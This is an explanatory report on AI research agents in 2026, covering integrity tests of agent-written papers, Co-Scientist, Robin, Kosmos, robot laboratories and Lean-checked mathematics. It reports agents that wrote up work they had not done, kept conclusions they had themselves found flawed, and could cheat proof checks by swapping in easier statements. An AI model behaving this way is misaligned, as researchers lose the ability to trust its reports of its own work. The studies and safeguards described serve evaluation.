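Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, ran a larger test that included some newer models. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. They also set the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched any that stopped early.

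Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done, or did not match the code or logs. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

This result is not directly comparable to the absence of reward hacking in the shadow evaluation, because the two groups counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made results look better, whereas a paper in the larger test failed on integrity if it missed any item on a checklist, so 114 is not a count of fraudulent papers. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers and received the best integrity score. The scientists wrote the conditions and edited the checklists but did not grade the papers.

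### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

The problem of a referee finding the right faults without improving the paper extends beyond two runs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, a collection of 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent learns what was already known and what puzzle remained, but not how the researchers solved it. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and the other 30 have a measurable target. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, giving 800 runs.

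Experts read complete runs and listed 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then searched each run's code, logs, data and report for them, and found about 16 per run. Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the total. In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged.

In one run, the agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had hardly learned anything. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review section, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure and never retrained the network.

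In another run, an agent misjudged where to focus its effort. Its score was the average over six problems. It was already ahead of the best published result on four of them, but its score on another was −12.1. The agent wrote in its log that this problem mattered most. After one failed attempt to fix it, the agent instead improved one of the four from 0.38 to 0.79, which raised the average by 0.07. Halving the −12.1 deficit would have raised it by about 1.

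The 82.5% figure is somewhat uncertain. The judge agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each kind of failure. They also say their labels are less reliable for the group of failures that includes this one, because those failures take more judgment to recognise than, say, a mismatch between report and code.

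They attribute the problem to the models rather than the scaffolds because it appears in all eight combinations. Their design doesn't support that conclusion. Six of the eight used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold can't be separated. Their explanation suggests a possible fix in the scaffold. Nothing forced the agent to act on its review, so the scaffold could reject a report until the agent changed either the result or the claim, though they did not test this.

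### When the agent chooses the question

In all these tests, people supplied the question or the puzzle behind it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left that choice to the agent, and also required it to answer an outside review before it finished. The only guidance on subject matter was a sentence or two pointing toward societal problems that can be studied with open data, along with a procedure for coming up with questions:

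1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind and marks them as obvious.
2. It lists at least six recent technologies and looks for fields outside computer science where they make a new judgment possible.
3. It writes at least 12 questions and checks, among other things, that the answer does not follow from definitions and that public data can settle it.
4. It scores the questions, gets a critique of the top five from a different model, and picks one.

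The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, then did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two hours to respond.

All five runs produced a finished paper without any research advice from people. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, but four of the five they chose relied on the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images. One of the four was whether these summaries could screen for changes in tree cover. The procedure probably contributed to this overlap, because few new technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

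The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal in 13 earlier development runs. In one run, nearly half the candidates concerned storage, caching and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Fujimura then replaced the field of computer science in the instructions with a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time, so these runs don't isolate the effect of that sentence.

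The required review changed the papers. The agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. In the last run, shuffled satellite data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, so the apparent benefit could have been noise. The draft's abstract still reported a benefit, which broke a rule the agent had written before seeing the results. After the review, the agent restated its main result as not established. This is some evidence that a scaffold can make an agent act on criticism, but there was no comparison group, and the agents in the shadow evaluation were already good at making claims more modest.

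The questions remained weak. Two other AI models reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, roughly workshop level. They rated novelty at 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design. No human has graded the papers in this evaluation. Fujimura also discloses adding the pilot run to the count after seeing three later results.

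### Whether present agents are built for discovery

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that such weaknesses come from how developers train and use the models. They accept that agents are useful collaborators, and they limit their argument to the natural sciences, where an experiment may take months and its result still needs interpretation. They exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can report an error within seconds.

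They give four reasons. AI draws researchers toward problems that are easy to measure and rich in data, which worsens the choice of problem before the agent starts. Models can't learn from published papers when to abandon an idea, because the papers leave out failed experiments and much practical laboratory knowledge. Post-training rewards answers that human raters prefer, which pushes models toward conventional hypotheses. Finally, most benchmarks test single predictions, and agents rarely get results back from physical experiments. For instance, a model searching for a better solid battery electrolyte may keep proposing familiar families of material, while people still have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture matters most.

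To test the claim about conventional hypotheses, Bisht and colleagues gave about 100 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four developers, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different developers' models. By another measure, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

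Asking several models adds less variety than one might hope. The experiment doesn't show that post-training is the cause, since the models also learned from similar text and were all extending the same paper. It also compares the models only with one another, and ten scientists who had just read that paper might propose similar extensions too.

The best objection to the position paper is that better models and scaffolds will close the gap. Bisht and colleagues answer that training on more published successes can't teach a model what failed experiments would, and that a larger model trained on the same preferences will settle on the same ideas. They also cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and the choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the scaffold did.

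But developers can train agents on more than published papers, including the failed experiments that agents themselves generate. The position paper itself describes a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists did. The paper's proposed remedies include training agents against scientific simulators, recording their failed hypotheses in a public registry and changing post-training to preserve variety. Most of these remedies extend current methods, so the case that today's agents lack something important is stronger than the case that developing those methods further can't supply it.

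## Biomedical research agents and the laboratory tests of their ideas

The projects in the last two sections needed little more than a computer. In biomedicine, an agent can suggest a drug within minutes, but someone then has to try it on living cells. On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems whose ideas had gone through such tests: Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse. Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments, and scientists run the experiments and analyse the results. Robin also analyses the results itself and uses them to choose what to test next.

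### How Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as the laboratory methods available. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six kinds of agent, all running on Google's Gemini models. The scientist can add ideas or criticism along the way.

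| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists |
| Reflection | Criticises each hypothesis and checks it against published work |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one |
| Evolution | Rewrites and improves hypotheses |
| Proximity | Works out which hypotheses resemble each other |
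| Meta-review | Takes an overview of the session, which feeds back into the other agents' work |

Gottweis and colleagues also tested the parts separately. When the Reflection agent had no web search, the system produced hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. The Ranking agent made better choices when it staged a debate between two hypotheses, and their order in the prompt affected its choices less.

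The ranking is a tournament with Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first one's expected win rate is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, against one rated 1,200. After the match, its rating changes by K × (result − 0.76), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how quickly ratings move. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a win adds about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 24. Upsets therefore change ratings the most, and the system can rank a large pool without comparing every possible pair.

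A language model, Gemini, decides who wins each match, whereas in chess the rules do. A high rating therefore means only that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis over others in the same pool. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a session had higher ratings than early ones, and Gottweis and colleagues conclude that quality improves with computing time. They may well be right, and they point out that the system does not optimise the rating directly. But feedback from earlier matches shapes later hypotheses, so the agents could partly be learning to produce the kind of hypothesis Gemini tends to pick.

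On the same rating, Co-Scientist's hypotheses scored higher than the best guesses of human experts on 15 difficult biomedical goals. They also scored higher than the output of several language models working alone, though two of these, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, were competitive while using much less computing time.

Human judges showed a weaker preference for Co-Scientist. On 11 of the goals, the experts who had written them ranked Co-Scientist and three language models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ordering would give each system an average of 2.5, so this is a slight preference from a small group. The experts rated Co-Scientist's ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

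### Leukaemia drugs and liver targets

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might also work against it. According to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI*, a panel of 30 experts assessed the suggestions and picked the most promising. The researchers then tested five drugs on leukaemia cells, and three were active against them. Gottweis and colleagues report that some candidates killed the cells selectively at concentrations a patient could plausibly receive, and that some drug combinations also worked.

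The three-out-of-five result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts would have succeeded with drugs they had picked unaided. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish and later fail in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on matching scientific claims to their evidence, suggests the suitably narrow conclusion that the system generated candidates that received support in cell experiments under expert guidance. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, notes that the leukaemia treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

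The second test was about liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at these targets reduced signs of scarring in human liver organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown from cells, and liver cells regenerated. When Google first announced the results in 2025, however, Steven O'Reilly of the British biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well established as treatments for fibrosis in the laboratory.

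### The bacterial DNA case

The third test used a question whose answer the scientists already knew. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can spread from one cell to another. To do so, a cf-PICI packs itself into a protein shell, much as a virus does. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, also need a tail to get into a cell, and each kind of tail fits only certain hosts. The Imperial group had asked how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in different species of bacteria when they make shells but no tails.

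Their experiments, not yet published, had shown that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages and so can enter any species those tails fit. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they picked a solved problem because a new hypothesis might take years to validate. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations within two days, ranked by priority. The top one matched the group's result.

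The full hypothesis had not been published anywhere, as the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported, but most of it was already in print. In 2023 the same group had published a paper about how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and Co-Scientist received that paper in its input. The researchers then thought that a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has since said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together.

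So Co-Scientist still had to drop a restriction that the humans had assumed. It may have just overlooked the restriction, and without a record of its reasoning on this point, it's hard to tell whether it had an insight or got lucky. Dropping the restriction was useful either way, since the people who knew the subject best had not done so in writing in 2023.

The comparison between two days and a decade is less fair. The decade included the experiments that showed the answer to be correct, while Co-Scientist only proposed it. The scientists had also already noticed that the spread across species needed explaining, and they gave the system exactly that question. A single question is little evidence of how often the system's top hypothesis is right. The other four hypotheses may be a better guide. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel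 mechanism of gene transfer*, report that some of the top five opened new lines of research in their laboratories, and nobody knew in advance whether those hypotheses were right.

### Robin's loop from papers to cells

Robin starts from the name of a disease and combines three specialised agents. Crow writes short literature summaries, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data. In *Robin*, the preprint that came a year before the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe this cycle:

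1. Robin writes questions about the disease, Crow answers them from the literature, and Robin proposes ten mechanisms that might cause the disease.
2. For each mechanism, Crow describes an assay, meaning a laboratory test that can measure whether a drug affects it. A language model compares these reports in pairs and ranks them.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs to try in the winning assay. Falcon writes a report on each, and the language model ranks these too.
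4. Scientists pick drugs from the top of the list, run the assay and upload the data.
5. Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the findings to propose follow-up experiments and more drugs.

Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, so Robin compares a random 300 and rates each drug with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of win-rate formula as Elo. The researchers took more care than usual with the judge, basing its instructions on specialists' choices between pairs of hypotheses. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the specialists' top ten. When shown the same pair twice, the judge chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the specialists. This shows that the judge consistently imitates expert opinion, but the experts could still be wrong about which drugs work.

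Ghareeb and colleagues tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells of the eye, swallows and digests the debris that the light-sensing cells shed. The swallowing, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase it.

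Robin read about 550 papers to produce its first list of drugs. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the reading time at about 30 minutes, against an estimated 540 hours by hand. The estimate for reading by hand assumes roughly an hour per paper, but a specialist choosing an assay would probably skim or skip most of them. AACR gives a different estimate, that the time needed to get to the point of an experiment fell from more than 300 hours to less than two.

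The researchers tested the top five candidates on ARPE-19 cells, a widely used line of human retinal cells. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads that glow once swallowed, because these were available. They compared treated cells with cells given only the solvent. Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports a nearly twofold increase, and a human analysis agreed.

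Robin then suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. The most notable result was a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin's next list of drugs included ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The researchers tested ten drugs from this round, and ripasudil did best.

### How large the effect was, and how new

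In the preprint, Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both first discarded debris, clumps and dead cells, then measured the glow of the remaining cells. The scientist also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that correction as minimal, so it can't explain a fourfold gap. The difference more likely comes from the choice of which cells to discard, which involves judgment. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives Robin's figure as 1.89, close to the scientist's, and an increase of just under twofold is the safer estimate.

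Finch's choices vary between runs, so it can analyse the same data ten times and combine the answers. This removes random mistakes but not ones that the runs share. ITIF also cites Finch's benchmark scores of 47.9% on biostatistics and 15.3% on bioinformatics, where the tasks depend more on multi-step reasoning about mechanisms.

It is also unclear whether ripasudil is better than Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues took the concentration of each drug from earlier papers, using 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ripasudil might have performed better partly because the cells received five times as much of it. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

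Robin's literature search had turned up one paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Other scientists had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. As far as the researchers know, nobody had proposed them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Robin's proposal therefore made a real but fairly short connection between published facts. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team does not consider it a "move-37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famously unexpected move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about both *Nature* papers, calling their hypotheses "largely straightforward" proposals that a particular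 drug will work for a particular disease.

A 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a second idea from Robin, which was to increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental compound that no one had used in humans or proposed for this disease. The update also reports validation in primary human retinal cells, which resemble the tissue in the eye more closely than a laboratory cell line does. None of these experiments involved patients.

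FutureHouse slightly overstates Robin's role when it says that Robin did all the intellectual work. People selected the drugs from the ranked list, replaced the test material and wrote the detailed prompts that Finch needs to give reliable results. Robin called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the researchers replaced its planning with a fixed script.

### Agents that work on existing data

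Testing a drug candidate requires a new experiment, but scientists also have a great deal of existing data that nobody has fully analysed. Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, analyses such data in sessions of up to 12 hours. It runs many copies of a literature agent and a data-analysis agent in parallel, and they share their findings through a structured summary. *Kosmos* (2025), by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, reports that the system reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code in an average session.

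Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They judged 47 of 55 statements based on data analysis and 23 of 28 from the literature to be accurate, but only 11 of the 19 that combined evidence into an interpretation. Interpretations are what a scientist would most want from a long session, and they are the hardest to check. Edison Scientific acknowledges that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant, so users may have to run it several times on one question.

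Scientists who used Kosmos estimated that a long session did the equivalent of six months of their own work. This estimate is an impression rather than a measurement, and it leaves out the time needed to identify the fifth of Kosmos's statements that are wrong.

OpenScientist is a similar open-source system. *Nature Medicine* published a paper on it in November 2026 with five case studies. Four of them are in the March preprint, *OpenScientist*, by Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), who report that analyses took minutes instead of weeks or months. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, with the analysis specified in advance, the agent identified the blood measurement that best predicted whether a brain scan would show amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the disease. In another, it built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood about as well as published models do. In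 a third, it proposed how damaged neurons lose control of the acidity in their waste-disposal compartments, a hypothesis that still needs to be tested in the laboratory.

The fourth study has the best design. The agent looked for patterns in data from patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and the researchers checked its hypotheses in a separate group of patients. The researchers also gave the agent a randomised version of the data, in which any pattern would be an accident, and it distinguished the real signals from the random ones. This is encouraging because some agents in BAITBENCH claimed to predict coin flips, but one dataset can't show how reliably the agent would make this distinction elsewhere.

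### Designing proteins with a general model

Co-Scientist and Robin mostly looked for new uses of existing molecules. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Scientists normally design such proteins with specialised models trained on protein sequences and structures, and some of those models were still used here to supply sequences and choose between candidates.

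Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), from the news site UA.News, reports that about 11% of the designs bound. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a laboratory would need to test only 26 of them to have a 95% chance of at least one success. In practice, some targets are much harder than others. BindCraft, a specialised program that Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, had success rates between 10% and 100% depending on the target, so 11% is at the low end of what dedicated tools achieve. The more notable result is that a general model can design binding proteins at all. Binding is also an early step, since a useful drug must change what the target does without harming the patient.

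### Language models that direct robot laboratories

People ran all the biology experiments described so far. An agent can run some experiments itself if the laboratory has machines that accept commands from software. The chemistry system Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's AI co-scientist, did this in 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, describes how GPT-4 read the manual for a liquid-handling robot, wrote code to control it and carried out two well-known types of reaction. GPT-4's first program used the wrong command for the heating module, but it corrected the mistake after consulting the manual again. People still had to move the sample plates between machines.

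More recent systems run larger experiments with less help. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist' that designs and runs its own experiments* (October 2026) reported on one that can go from a hypothesis to an interpretation of the results with minimal human input. In February 2026, OpenAI and the American biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks announced another, in which GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's automated laboratory.

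GPT-5's task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis. In this method, scientists break open bacteria, take out the machinery that makes proteins, and mix it with DNA, a source of energy, salts and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict and scientists have to search for it. GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, each with a different recipe, and a program rejected any design that the robots could not physically carry out. The robots then mixed the reactions, let them run and measured the protein, and GPT-5 analysed the data before designing the next plates.

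Over six rounds, the laboratory tried more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from the previous record of $698 per gram to $422. GPT-5 beat the record only after the researchers had given it a computer, web access and relevant papers, so some of the improvement may have come from published work. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals and improved the procedure.

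This problem was unusually well suited to hill-climbing, with the laboratory as GPT-5's verifier. The reactions contain no living cells and finish within hours. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield, and yield and cost together give a clear score. However, all the experiments used that one protein, so the recipes may not work well for others.

### Why the physical step slows everything else

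Robin's assay is a more typical case. The cells had to cover the bottom of their wells and then grow for seven more days before they were ready. The test took about four hours, one with the drug alone and three with the beads. Robin's reading took half an hour, a tiny part of the cycle. *Conjecture machines* therefore treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest new question for science funders.

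Noisy assays make the delay worse. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 drug candidates, of which 10 work, with an assay that detects 80% of those and wrongly passes 5% of the others. It should expect 8 true successes and 4 or 5 false ones. If an agent fills the list with weaker ideas and only 2 of the 100 work, the laboratory should expect 1.6 true successes and 4.9 false ones, so about three-quarters of its apparent successes will be false. Repeating the assay removes many of these mistakes but takes more cells and weeks. An agent that produces hypotheses faster than people can test them is therefore useful only if it also ranks them well, which is why the weak evidence for the tournament ratings matters.

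Papers also leave out much practical laboratory knowledge, as Bisht and colleagues pointed out. Errington, Denis and colleagues documented this in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), after trying to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. No paper described its experiment in enough detail for the team to write a protocol, the step-by-step lab instructions, without asking the original scientists. For about a third of the experiments, those scientists did not reply or were no help. Other experts reviewed the team's protocols, but 67% of those it began carrying out still needed changes. The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

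Language models learn from the same incomplete papers. They can write a protocol that reads well and omits how hard to shake a tube or what healthy cells look like on the fifth day. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin produces outlines and cannot yet write precise protocols that a laboratory could execute. A scientist fills such gaps without thinking about it, as they did when they replaced Robin's suggested material with beads, but a robot needs every detail. Ginkgo's automatic check catches instructions that its machines can't follow. It can't catch a feasible experiment that answers the wrong question. (Missing bench skill also hinders people who want to misuse biology, which is one reason why the safety of these systems depends partly on how good they become at giving practical help.)

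Both *Nature* papers call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative and unpublished results, according to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International. ITIF wants more investment in shared robotic facilities. A laboratory with enough robots could have tested all 30 of Robin's first candidates at once instead of only five, though the cells would still have needed seven days.

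## Mathematics, where results can be checked by computer

Once someone has written a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step without laboratory experiments. This is probably one reason AI has advanced much further in mathematics than in the laboratory sciences.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make partial progress on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the result implies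 that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8).

Newer results have already overtaken some of these. In November, an Anthropic model settled the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a similar sequence for matrix multiplication. The October release showed that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices need not grow faster than about n^(9/4), and in late November OpenAI proved that no method can do better.

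### The success rate

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model fully or partially solved 372 of them, or about 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions alone come to about 234 problems, or about 5.9% of the total.

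Publishing the number of attempts was an improvement on OpenAI's August release of ten proofs, when the company did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). But the success rate depends heavily on how hard the 4,000 problems were. Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The gap could come from differences in the problems, the computing budget or the way of counting.

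The rate also doesn't show differences in effort. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, OpenAI spent nearly 11 times that for each problem with a result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing.

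A few results were wrong. One manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and broke a construction in two others, and OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Such errors are more serious when papers depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new papers from the same release.

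### What a proof checker does

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code for a proof checker, but about 45% of the 722 did. The code is in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. A proof goes through Lean in four steps:

1. A person or an AI model writes the theorem's statement in Lean. The definitions come from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked, or the author adds new ones.
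2. The author writes the proof, often as a series of commands such as "simplify this expression". Lean expands these into a proof object, a full record of the reasoning.
3. A program called the kernel checks that every step in the record follows from definitions, earlier theorems, axioms and rules of logic. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.
4. An audit lists the axioms behind the finished theorem. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a step they have not proved yet, and, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, the audit reveals any that remain.

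The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how, so a theorem it accepts can be trusted even if the author is unreliable. This is a much stronger check than The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, which accepted about half of the weak papers it was given.

An agent might still try to cheat, for example by replacing the statement with an easier one. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, guards against this. Someone specifies the statement and the permitted axioms in advance, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves that statement using only those axioms. It can also check the proof with a second kernel, which is useful because Lean's own kernel has had a bug that undermined its guarantee.

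Writing a proof in Lean used to be the most laborious part of checking it by computer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that it was hard to tell without expert review whether they were correct. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a newer model was translating its own proofs into Lean. Taylor now verifies his own papers with AI help, and offers instructions for other mathematicians who have a subscription to a leading model.

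Checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by compiling it. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What a proof checker cannot settle

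Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is worse. If a formal statement accidentally covered only numbers that are both positive and negative, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since no such number exists.

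These mistakes are harder to catch when a statement relies on long new definitions. The statement about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition, so an expert can check it quickly. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Another company, Axiom, has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, using about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code for the definitions in the statement. Xena argues that the best evidence for these definitions is the proof itself. That is reasonable, since a badly defined group would often make the classification false, but the proof does not rule out every mistake.

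The code may also prove less than the paper does. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena has no reason to think that the remaining files would fail a careful check, but as of mid-November nobody had checked them all.

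A proof checker also can't tell whether a theorem matters. One of the October papers computes the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in fewer steps than the n log n barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The new running time is about n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice, though he argues that the ideas behind such proofs may prove useful once people understand them. Lean would certify a trivial theorem in exactly the same way. To rank the problems in its FrontierMath collection by significance, the research group Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* relies on the opinions of mathematicians. (A correct result can also be harmful to publish, as with weaknesses in cryptography.)

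### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

OpenAI's release did not include a well-known conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009 about how much of its input a quantum computer has to read. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer because its input has a hidden repeating pattern. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot achieve such a reduction for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

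The conjecture itself concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

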